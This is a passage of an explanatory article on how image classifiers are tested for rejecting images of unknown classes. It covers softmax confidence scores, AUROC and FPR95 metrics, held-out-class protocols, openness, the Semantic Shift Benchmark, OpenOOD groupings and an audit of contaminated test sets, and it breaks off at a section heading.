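# Testing whether image classifiers reject unknown classes: building and scoring the evaluation sets

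## What it means for a classifier to reject an unknown class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled, and usually test it on other photographs of the same classes. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour pictures, has ten classes, including cat, dog, frog and ship. ImageNet-1K has a thousand. Neither list covers nearly everything people photograph, so a classifier in everyday use will sooner or later receive a picture of something outside its list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The sensible response is to decline to answer, but an ordinary classifier has no way to do so. Researchers have spent more than a decade adding this ability and testing whether it works.

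A known class is one that the developers trained the classifier to name. An unknown class is not on the classifier's label list, and the classifier should reject its images. Developers sometimes use images from a few unlisted classes, called negative classes, in training or in validation, the tuning stage before the final test. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) call these classes "known unknowns" to distinguish them from "unknown unknowns", which nobody has collected in advance.

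### Why the classifier always answers

A neural network classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each known class. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Take an invented classifier with three known classes, cat, dog and horse, and give it a photograph of a fox.

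| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| Dog | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| Horse | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

The classifier labels the fox a dog, with a probability of 84%. The calculation is correct, but the three probabilities have to add up to one (the table rounds them), and there is no fourth row for "none of these". If the three logits had been almost equal, each class would have received about a third, and the program would still have returned the label with the slightly higher probability.

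The exponential also magnifies small differences. Adding 1 to the dog logit raises the probability of "dog" from 84% to 94%. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from all three does not change the probabilities, although every class now has much weaker support. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring an image by its largest logit instead, which depends on their overall level.

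A classifier can assign a high probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then tested it on random noise and typeface characters. Its top probability averaged 91% on the noise and 92% on the characters, compared with 86% on the real digits it misclassified.

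### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To reject an image, a system needs a confidence score, a single number that should be higher when the image looks more like a known class. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability, which is now the standard baseline, called maximum softmax probability (MSP). The system rejects every image whose score falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.80, the system makes one kind of error: it accepts an unknown image, the fox, and labels it a dog. If the threshold is raised to 0.90, the system rejects the fox, but it makes the other kind of error by also rejecting every photograph of a real cat, dog or horse that scores under 0.90. If a badly lit dog scores 0.82, no threshold on this score can accept the dog and reject the fox.

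Researchers mostly report two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

MSP did well in the original tests when measured by AUROC. It separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and handwritten digits from typeface characters with 85%. The scene pictures received an average top probability of 72%, which is high for images outside the known classes. The CIFAR-10 photographs tended to score higher still, so a score can rank images usefully even when it is misleading as a measure of confidence.

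Bendale and Boult are more critical, arguing that a softmax threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. They report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive low probabilities. The two findings are compatible because AUROC measures how well the scores rank known images above unknown ones, while a deployed system needs a single threshold, and images on the wrong side of it are wrongly accepted or rejected.

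### Neighbouring tasks and their names

In open-set recognition, a system must classify images of known classes correctly and reject images of unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues call the set of known classes C and the set of unknown classes U. The system is trained only on images from C and tested on images from both C and U. For each test image, it returns probabilities over the classes in C and a score for whether the image belongs to any of them.

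Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of separating images that resemble the training data from those that don't. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as open-set recognition, though researchers in the two fields study it differently. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset by class, for instance training on six of the MNIST digits and testing on the remaining four. OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as known and another as unknown, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They are also more willing to train on extra images from outside the label list, which open-set researchers discourage.

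Misclassification detection, by contrast, uses only test images from known classes, and the score should separate the images the classifier names correctly from those it gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested MSP on this task and got an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. *TrustLoRA* (2025) combines the two problems as failure detection, in which the system should accept an image only if it belongs to a known class and the classifier has named it correctly.

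| Test image | Open-set recognition and OOD detection | Misclassification detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, named correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Known class, named wrongly | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Unknown class | Reject | Not in the test | Reject |

The word "distribution" causes most of the confusion in these terms, because images can differ from the training data in more than one way. A semantic shift is a change in what the picture depicts, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and horses. A covariate shift is a change in how the picture looks, with the class unchanged, such as a pencil sketch of a dog, or a dog in fog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, and a sketch of a fox differs from the training data on both.

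Authors do not agree on which of these shifts "OOD" covers. Vaze and colleagues use it for every form of shift and reserve "open-set" for new classes, but Yang and colleagues say that mainstream OOD detection is also about new classes. "C-OOD" refers to new classes in Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv's *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (2023), but to covariate shift in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) writes "unknown class rejection" instead, because "distribution" refers mainly to the class labels in work on rejection, but to the look of the images in work on whether classifiers still name known classes correctly under changed conditions. It is safest to check which images a paper's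 detector was supposed to reject.

Researchers disagree about whether a system should reject the dog in fog, not just about what to call it. Many would say no, since a good classifier ought to recognise a dog in any weather. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) gives a counterexample from medical imaging, where a covariate shift can hide or remove the cues that a clinical decision depends on. The image still has a true label, but the picture no longer supports it, so it is better to discard the prediction.

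Existing scores do not separate new classes from changes in how known classes look. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detection methods, setting each threshold so that the method rejected 75% of images from new classes. At these thresholds, all seven also rejected correctly classified images of known classes, and they rejected significantly more when the images were corrupted or artistic renditions than when they were ordinary ImageNet photographs.

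### Two definitions of a correct rejection

Under the class rule, a rejection is correct if the image belongs to no known class. A second definition, the error rule, counts a rejection as correct if the classifier would have named the image wrongly. By this rule, the classifier should reject the foggy dog only if it would have misnamed it.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for the error rule in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call the detection of all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. One of their examples is an unaltered photograph of a frog from the CIFAR-10 test set, which a ResNet-34 (a standard network design) labels a ship. Under the class rule, the system should accept the photograph because frog is a known class, but under the error rule it should reject the photograph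 because the model's label is wrong.

The rules cannot conflict on images of unknown classes. The classifier can only return known labels, so, as Galil and colleagues note, it misclassifies every such image by definition. The rules can conflict only on images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every other image, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it would stop. Across 18 experiments with new classes, the median share was below 93%, so even a perfect detector would typically let through more than 7% of the errors.

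But that figure depends heavily on the mix of images. Their ResNet-34 correctly classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which leaves 630 errors. With 10,000 images of unknown classes added, the perfect detector stops 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 added, it stops 61%. Where unknown classes are rare, most of the harm may come from misclassified images of known classes, such as frogs labelled as ships.

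The choice of rule can also change which method looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across 54 test scenarios, which included covariate shifts and deliberate attacks as well as new classes. The detectors ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on rejecting the classifier's errors or on rejecting OOD images. A method called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the errors, but not the largest share of the OOD images.

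The error rule is practical because it doesn't require deciding where the training distribution ends, which is hard. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became a different kind of data. Spratling also prefers the rule, arguing that rejection exists to protect users from unreliable predictions. Later work on safety monitors has adopted it, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024).

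Under the error rule, the right answer depends on the network. A better classifier that recognises the frog must accept the photograph that the ResNet-34 must reject, so two systems tested on the same pictures face different tasks. The error rule also mixes poor naming with failure to notice a new class, and some users care specifically about the new class. Yang and colleagues point out that novelty detection, a closely related task, uses unfamiliar images for further learning, and a misread frog is no use for that. The class rule is the more direct test of whether a classifier notices unknown classes, provided the evaluator also reports wrong names. The error rule is more relevant when deciding whether to trust a deployed system's answers.

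### Open space, and why every test set is a sample

The formal study of the problem goes back to 2013, when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues described it for a single class of interest in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. (They use "negative" more broadly than above, to include training images from the other known classes.) Each image is represented as a point in a space of measured features. Suppose the class of interest is "dog" and the training set also contains frogs and birds. A linear support vector machine, a common classifier of the time, draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the rest. It labels every image on the dog side as a dog, even a raccoon that lies far from any dog in the training set.

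Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known data open space. They define open space risk as the volume of open space that the classifier labels "dog", divided by the total volume that it labels "dog". If four fifths of the dog region lies far from any training example, the risk is 0.8. They define open-set recognition as finding the function that minimises open space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Without the error term, a classifier could keep the risk low by labelling only a tiny region around one training photograph "dog", and so reject most of the dogs in its training set.

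Bendale and Boult observe that the definition does not specify how to measure distance from the training data, or in which space. It gives designers a goal, but it does not give evaluators a number they can compute for a modern network. Evaluators instead show the system images of unknown classes and count its mistakes. No collection of such images can represent every unknown class, since "each negative example is negative in its own way," a line Scheirer and colleagues quote from Zhou and Huang.

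Galil and colleagues point out that the full ImageNet database has about 20,000 classes beyond the thousand in ImageNet-1K, and that there are about 2.5 × 10^1722 ways to pick 1,000 of them as the unknown classes. Those are only the classes that somebody has already named and photographed. The choice of classes also matters. One of the 20,000 is the viceroy, a butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, which is an ImageNet-1K class. All 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs, an error that a test set without viceroys would not have revealed.

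## Choosing which classes will be unknown

The easiest way to choose a sample of unknown classes is to hold out some classes from a labeled dataset. Most open-set papers have done this with small images and few classes. Later benchmarks choose unknown classes by how close they are in meaning to the known ones, which makes a good score easier to interpret.

### Holding out classes from a small dataset

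The standard protocols come from Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*. They randomly pick six of the ten classes in each of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 as known and leave the other four as unknown.

In two variants, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are the four in CIFAR-10 that are not animals (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). The unknown classes are 10 or 50 animals drawn at random from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. Neal and colleagues kept animals out of the known set so that no unknown class would overlap with a known one. Their largest test used TinyImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution, with 20 classes known and 180 unknown.

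When known and unknown classes come from a single dataset, their images share a source and size, so a system can't easily score well just by detecting a difference in image style. CIFAR+10 protects less against this problem because a system might separate vehicles from animals by colour or texture. Vaze and colleagues doubt that a good score on it is any evidence of recognising new classes.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which classes are drawn. There are 210 ways to choose six known classes out of ten. One draw from CIFAR-10 might hold back all four vehicles and keep the six animals, so the unknown images would look very little like the known ones. Another might hold back the dog and the truck but keep the cat and the automobile, which would make the unknown images much harder to reject. Neal and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment on five random splits and averaged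 the results.

An average over only five splits is imprecise. On CIFAR-10, Neal and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 67.7% for MSP and 69.9% for their own method, with a standard deviation across splits of 3.8 points for each. This gives each five-split average a standard error of about 1.7 points. If two research groups had each tested one of these methods on their own five splits, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the choice of splits alone could have produced the 2.2-point gap. Running both methods on the same five splits is fairer because a difficult split then affects both.

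Copying a figure from another paper's table is riskier still. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) lists an AUROC of 71.1% on CIFAR-10 for C2AE, a method that looks for unknown images by trying to reconstruct them. Vaze and colleagues list 89.5% for the same method on the same benchmark. The name "CIFAR-10, six known and four unknown" doesn't specify the splits, the training or the details of the evaluation. An evaluator should publish the exact class lists and rerun the competing methods on them.

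### Openness counts classes but not their similarity

Researchers often describe the difficulty of a split by its openness, a measure that goes back to Scheirer and colleagues. With K known classes and U unknown ones, the version that Miller and colleagues use comes to

openness = 1 − √(2K / (2K + U))

With no unknown classes, the fraction is 1 and openness is zero. Openness rises towards 100% as unknown classes increasingly outnumber known ones. For six known and four unknown classes, the fraction is 12/16, its square root is 0.866, and openness is 13.4%. For CIFAR+10, the fraction is 8/18 and openness is 33.3%. For TinyImageNet, the fraction is 40/220 and openness is 57.4%.

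Neal and colleagues define openness differently, as 1 − √(K / (K + U)). Their formula gives 22.5% for the six-and-four split, so openness figures from two papers may not be on the same scale. The table shows both versions beside the AUROC that Neal and colleagues reported for MSP.

| Test | Known | Unknown | Openness (Miller) | Openness (Neal) | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 97.8% |
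| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% | 57.7% |

Openness predicts these results poorly. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same openness, yet their AUROCs are 30 points apart. CIFAR+50 is far more open than CIFAR-10 but easier, probably because telling trucks from animals is easier than telling cats from dogs. Going from 10 unknown animal classes to 50 nearly doubles the openness but lowers AUROC by only about one point.

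The datasets in the table differ in other ways, but Vaze and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as known and drew unknown classes at random from the rest of ImageNet, first 1,000 and then 10,000. Openness by the Miller formula rose from 18.4% to 59.2%, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. When they replaced one set of 1,000 unknown classes with another closer in meaning to the known ones, openness stayed at 18.4% and AUROC fell by five to six points.

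Miller and colleagues acknowledge that visual similarity also affects difficulty. Openness is still a useful summary of how many classes a test has, but it can't replace a description of the classes themselves.

### Choosing unknown classes from a tree of meanings

When the split is random, an evaluator can't know in advance whether the unknown classes will be near or far from the known ones, and so can't tell in which situations a method will work. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) raise this objection in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* and choose their classes deliberately, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so an evaluator can select all dogs or all four-legged animals by taking every class below one branch.

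Their three protocols, P1, P2 and P3, divide up parts of ImageNet-1K. Each also has negative classes for the methods that train on them.

| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals, such as food, vehicles and devices |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

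In P1 the unknown classes are far from the known ones, so rejection should be easy, but naming the known classes is hard because the classifier has to tell 116 kinds of dog apart. In P2, known and unknown images share features such as fur. P3 draws known, negative and unknown classes from the same branches, including dogs, birds, insects and furniture. For example, the Chihuahua is known, the Japanese spaniel is negative and the Pekinese is unknown. Palechor and colleagues expected rejection to be hardest in P3. Ranking the protocols by openness would instead make P3 the easiest. Counting only known and unknown classes, openness is 23.7% for P1, 27.8% for P2 and 19.5% for P3.

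Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in three ways on each protocol. The softmax version trained only on known classes. The background version had one extra output for all negative images. The entropic version learned to give negative images the same probability for every known class. The table first gives the share of known images each version classified correctly with no rejection, then the share it both accepted and classified correctly with the threshold set to accept 10% of the unknown images.

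| Protocol | Training | No rejection | 10% of unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| P1 | Background | 66.3% | 51.9% |
| P1 | Entropic | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| P2 | Softmax | 68.3% | 44.3% |
| P2 | Background | 61.6% | 33.9% |
| P2 | Entropic | 66.4% | 47.6% |
| P3 | Softmax | 77.7% | 54.0% |
| P3 | Background | 76.4% | 54.3% |
| P3 | Entropic | 76.3% | 56.8% |

Entropic training beats plain softmax by almost 12 points on P1 but by only about three on P2 and P3, so an evaluator who ran only P1 would overestimate the improvement. The background version is worse than softmax on P1 and P2 and matches it on P3. Palechor and colleagues conclude that the two methods trained on negative classes learn to reject those classes well, but that much of the benefit disappears on classes not seen in training, unless these are far from the known ones.

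The order of difficulty only partly matches the intended one. P1 is clearly the easiest for rejection, at least with entropic training, which loses less than two points there. P2 and P3 are hard to rank. Plain softmax loses about 24 points on each, but it loses a larger share of its starting accuracy on P2. One possible reason is that the unknown classes in P2 are closer to the known classes than the label "other four-legged animals" suggests. The published class list includes eight toy dogs, among them the Chihuahua and the toy terrier.

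### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test for new classes while keeping other kinds of change small. It has an ImageNet part and three made from datasets of birds, cars and aircraft.

For ImageNet, all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are known. The candidates for unknown classes come from a cleaned-up version of the full database, which has about 11,000 classes, including the known ones. Vaze and colleagues measured the distance between two classes as the length of the path between them in ImageNet's tree. They added up each candidate's distances to all the known classes, ranked the candidates by this total, and selected 1,000 "Easy" classes with large totals and 1,000 "Hard" classes with small totals.

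Adding up distances favours classes that are fairly close to many known classes over those that are very close to one. Suppose a tree has cat, dog and fox under "carnivore" and zebra under "ungulate", with both branches under "animal". Truck and van are under "motor vehicle", which is under "vehicle". "Animal" and "vehicle" meet at the top. The known classes are cat, dog, fox and truck.

| Candidate | Steps to cat | Steps to dog | Steps to fox | Steps to truck | Total |
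|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Van | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

The zebra has the smaller total, so it would count as harder, although a classifier is surely more likely to mistake a van for a truck than a zebra for a fox. The viceroy butterfly has the same problem because its closeness to the monarch is just one of a thousand terms in the sum.

For the specialised datasets, the difficulty of an unknown class depends on how closely it resembles the most similar known class. The bird dataset, CUB, has 200 species and labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues described each species by how often each attribute appears in its photographs, then compared these descriptions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If hooked bill and yellow breast were the only attributes,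 a species with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 would have a similarity of 0.99 to one with 0.8 and 0.2, and of 0.22 to one with 0.1 and 0.9. They tried a million random choices of 100 known species and kept the one that left the most difficult unknown species.

The aircraft dataset already groups its classes by manufacturer and family. An Easy unknown aircraft comes from a different manufacturer than every known one. A Medium one shares a manufacturer with a known aircraft but not a family, and a Hard one shares the family, as the Airbus A330-300 does with the A330-200. For cars, the authors compared class names. Easy unknown cars have the same make as a known car but a different model, while the hardest differ only in the year. The authors call the car split the most troublesome part of the benchmark, because cars with similar names don't always look similar.

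They then compared the largest-logit score with ARPL on the benchmark. ARPL learns a point for each class to represent everything outside that class, and scores an image by its distance from these points. The table gives both methods' AUROCs, with Medium and Hard classes combined.

| Part | Known classes | Unknown classes, Easy / Hard | Largest logit, Easy / Hard | ARPL, Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
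| Birds | 100 | 32 / 68 | 88.3% / 79.3% | 83.5% / 75.5% |
| Cars | 98 | 76 / 22 | 94.0% / 82.2% | 94.8% / 83.6% |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 30 | 90.7% / 82.3% | 87.0% / 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 78.7% / 72.8% | 79.3% / 74.0% |

The largest logit and ARPL both do 5 to 12 points worse on the Hard classes in every dataset, so the selection worked. The largest logit does better than ARPL on birds and aircraft, and ARPL does better on cars and ImageNet.

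An unknown class's distance in meaning from the known classes is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a network to reject. In a separate experiment, Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and tested it with photographs from CIFAR-10 and with random noise, which resembles no class. The largest-logit score detected the noise less well than the photographs, with an AUROC of 73.5% compared with 77.7%.

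### Better classifiers usually reject better

Closed-set accuracy is the share of known-class images that a classifier names correctly when it can't reject any. Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy also tend to be better at rejecting unknown classes.

They first trained three methods (MSP and two versions of ARPL) on five of the small-image benchmarks, with five splits each. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight line. But that figure combines easy datasets such as MNIST with hard ones such as TinyImageNet. Accuracy and AUROC are both high on an easy dataset whatever the method, so some of the correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets.

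On ImageNet the known classes stayed the same and only the network changed. Across networks of several designs, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the Hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the Easy ones. In a linear fit, accuracy therefore accounts for about 77% and 40% of the variation in AUROC. For five ResNets of increasing depth, the correlation was at least 0.99 on both sets, but five networks from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

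The most convincing experiment kept the network and the dataset, TinyImageNet, fixed and improved the training in stages. It used the largest-logit score.

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs with a basic recipe | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs and a better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
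| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| A gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC rise together, but not in proportion. The first improvement added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets below 100% for the correct class, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC. It seems to help rejection in some way that accuracy doesn't measure.

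Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation for the link. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies these by weights to get the logits. During training on CIFAR-10, the features of known images grew much larger than those of unknown images. Larger features let the network give the right class a higher score, but smaller features work better on ambiguous training images. A stronger classifier produces larger features for clear examples of known classes, while the features of images from new classes tend to stay small, like those of ambiguous images.

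Differences in training can distort comparisons between rejection methods. The AUROC of 57.7% for MSP on TinyImageNet, which later papers copied as the baseline, came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. The stronger version of ARPL, at 78.2%, beat that baseline by more than 20 points. When Vaze and colleagues gave both approaches the improved training, ARPL reached 82.5% and the plain classifier, scored by its largest logit, reached 83.0%. Most of the apparent progress had come from training the classifier better. A comparison of rejection methods should always report closed-set accuracy, and preferably give every method the same training.

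The link has exceptions. On birds, ARPL and the largest-logit method had almost the same accuracy, 85.9% and 86.2%, but differed by 4.8 points of AUROC on the Easy classes. The trend also seemed weaker at very high accuracy, possibly because AUROC is then near its maximum too. A vision transformer, a newer network design, rejected unknown ImageNet classes better than expected from its accuracy, but it had an unfair advantage because its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem with the birds, cars and aircraft by starting from a network trained on pictures of places rather than on ImageNet.

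Palechor and colleagues later produced results that bear on this link, although they didn't set out to test it. They saved each network during training and chose the version that did best on validation images of known and negative classes. For plain softmax on P1, that version came after 20 epochs and had an accuracy of 66.7%. With 1% of unknown images accepted, it accepted and correctly named 54.3% of the known ones. After 120 epochs, accuracy had risen to 67.8%, but the share of known images accepted and correctly named had dropped to 32.6%. On P2, extra training improved both. The P1 result shows higher accuracy alongside much worse rejection of far unknowns, which fits the weaker correlation on the Easy ImageNet classes. Accuracy is a good first guess at how well a classifier will reject unknowns, particularly near ones, but rejection still has to be tested directly.

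### Deciding whether a close class may count as unknown

The hardest tests use classes very close to the known ones, but some of these are not clearly unknown. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on two pets, a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, and then shown a poodle. If the labels stand for breeds, the classifier should reject the poodle as new, but if they stand for "dog" and "cat", it should accept the poodle as a dog. Two training classes are too few to determine which is meant, whereas a classifier trained to separate a hundred bird species has plenty of evidence that the labels refer to species.

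A class may count as unknown only if no label on the classifier's list correctly names it. P2 treats the toy terrier as unknown, although the known classes include the Yorkshire terrier and several other terriers. This is acceptable because P2 has labels for particular breeds but none for terriers in general, so no known label is correct for a toy terrier. If "terrier" were on the list, the toy terrier would be a subclass of it, and the classifier would be right to accept the picture. WordNet places the toy terrier under "toy dog" and the known terriers under "hunting dog", but this separation does not settle the question, since most people would call a toy terrier a terrier.

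The difference between the unknown class and the known classes also has to be visible. An expert can tell a viceroy butterfly from a monarch in a good photograph, so the viceroy is a fair unknown class, though a very hard one. But two model years of the same car may look identical from the front. The classifier can't be expected to reject a picture that contains no evidence of the difference, so an evaluator should remove such pairs or report them separately.

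Classes that are parts of other objects are harder to use as unknowns. "Car wheel" and "sports car" are both ImageNet-1K classes. If sports cars are known and car wheels are unknown, a classifier shown a wheel on a sports car could defensibly answer "sports car" or reject the image. A photograph of a wheel leaning against a wall is a fair test. It is safest to leave "car wheel" out of the unknown set unless somebody has checked its photographs one by one.

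The same problem can arise between classes that are far apart in the tree. In P1, every dog class is known and the unknown classes are non-animals. One of these unknown classes is "muzzle", the device that fits over an animal's snout, and many photographs of a muzzle probably include the dog wearing it.

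## Collecting photographs of unknown classes and checking them

A photograph collected for an unknown class may also show an object from a known class, a problem called contamination. For example, if dogs are a known class and muzzles are not, a photograph labelled "muzzle" may show a dog wearing one. A classifier is right to accept that photograph, but the test counts this as an error. Contamination is common in the test sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K, and several newer datasets exist mainly to avoid it.

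### Reusing a whole dataset as unknown

Most evaluators reuse existing photographs rather than collect new ones. They usually take several datasets that share no categories with the dataset of known classes, as *OpenOOD* (2022) describes. This takes little work because the images are already public.

Four sources became popular for testing ImageNet-1K classifiers. Textures has 5,640 photographs sorted by 47 patterns, such as "striped" and "bubbly". iNaturalist is a website where people post pictures of wildlife, and the usual test set takes 10,000 of them from 110 plant species. SUN and Places are collections of scenes, and evaluators typically use about 10,000 images from 50 classes in each. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) acknowledges that some SUN categories overlap with ImageNet-1K, and uses only 50 that don't. But comparing class names doesn't show whether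 a photograph also contains an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

The OpenOOD project combines such datasets into standard benchmarks with shared code. In its 2022 version, a dataset counted as near if only its classes differed from the known ones, and far if the images also looked clearly different. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) revised the groups in *OpenOOD v1.5* as follows.

| Known dataset | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
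|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard is the Hard ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. NINCO and OpenImage-O are newer sets whose makers checked the images one by one.

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unknown datasets by content into near sets, which show objects as CIFAR does, and far sets, which show digits, textures and scenes. They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two older test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious artefacts made the images trivial to detect.

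OpenOOD v1.5 groups its ImageNet-1K test sets by how well existing methods detected them and calls the harder ones near, because ImageNet-1K covers too many subjects to draw a clear line between near and far meanings. Since "near" here means little more than "difficult", results on these groups can't show that resemblance to known classes makes an image hard to reject. On CIFAR-100, where the paper does group test sets by content, MSP detected the near sets better than the far ones, with AUROCs of 80.3% and 77.8%.

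Separate groups are still useful because the method that does better on one may do worse on the other. For example, ViM combines a network's features with its logits to produce a score. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, ViM reached an AUROC of 92.7% on the far group, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On the near group, ViM reached 72.1% and MSP reached 76.0%. A plain average over the five test sets would put ViM about three points ahead and hide its weakness on the harder images. Researchers still use the same five sets, for example in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

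### The 2023 audit

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each commonly used test set for objects from any ImageNet-1K class, including objects in the background. It left unclear images out of the count.

A set of unknown classes can be contaminated with known ones in two ways. Contamination is categorical when a class in the set overlaps with a known class. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Contamination is incidental when the class is unknown but a picture also shows a known object, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky", a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra among the "striped" images in Textures. An evaluator can find categorical contamination by reading the class lists carefully, but has to look at the pictures to find incidental contamination.

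| Test set | Origin | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | Full ImageNet database | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | Full ImageNet database | 41.6% |
| C-OOD, from Galil and colleagues | Full ImageNet database | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Full ImageNet database | 32.1% |
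| 360 classes used by Bendale and Boult | 2010 ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Full ImageNet database | 20.2% |
| Textures, four patterns removed | 43 patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Flickr photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

SUN was not in the audit. The two rows for Textures show that checking class names may achieve little. Other researchers had already dropped four patterns that match ImageNet-1K classes, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but a fifth of the remaining images still showed a known object.

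The sets drawn from the full ImageNet database do badly even though their makers excluded every ImageNet-1K class. One reason is that the full database has both general and specific classes, so an "unknown" class may include a known class or be part of one. Another is that WordNet leaves out some obvious connections. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are a known class. "Alley cat" overlaps with the known cat classes in the same way.

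### How contamination changes a score and a ranking

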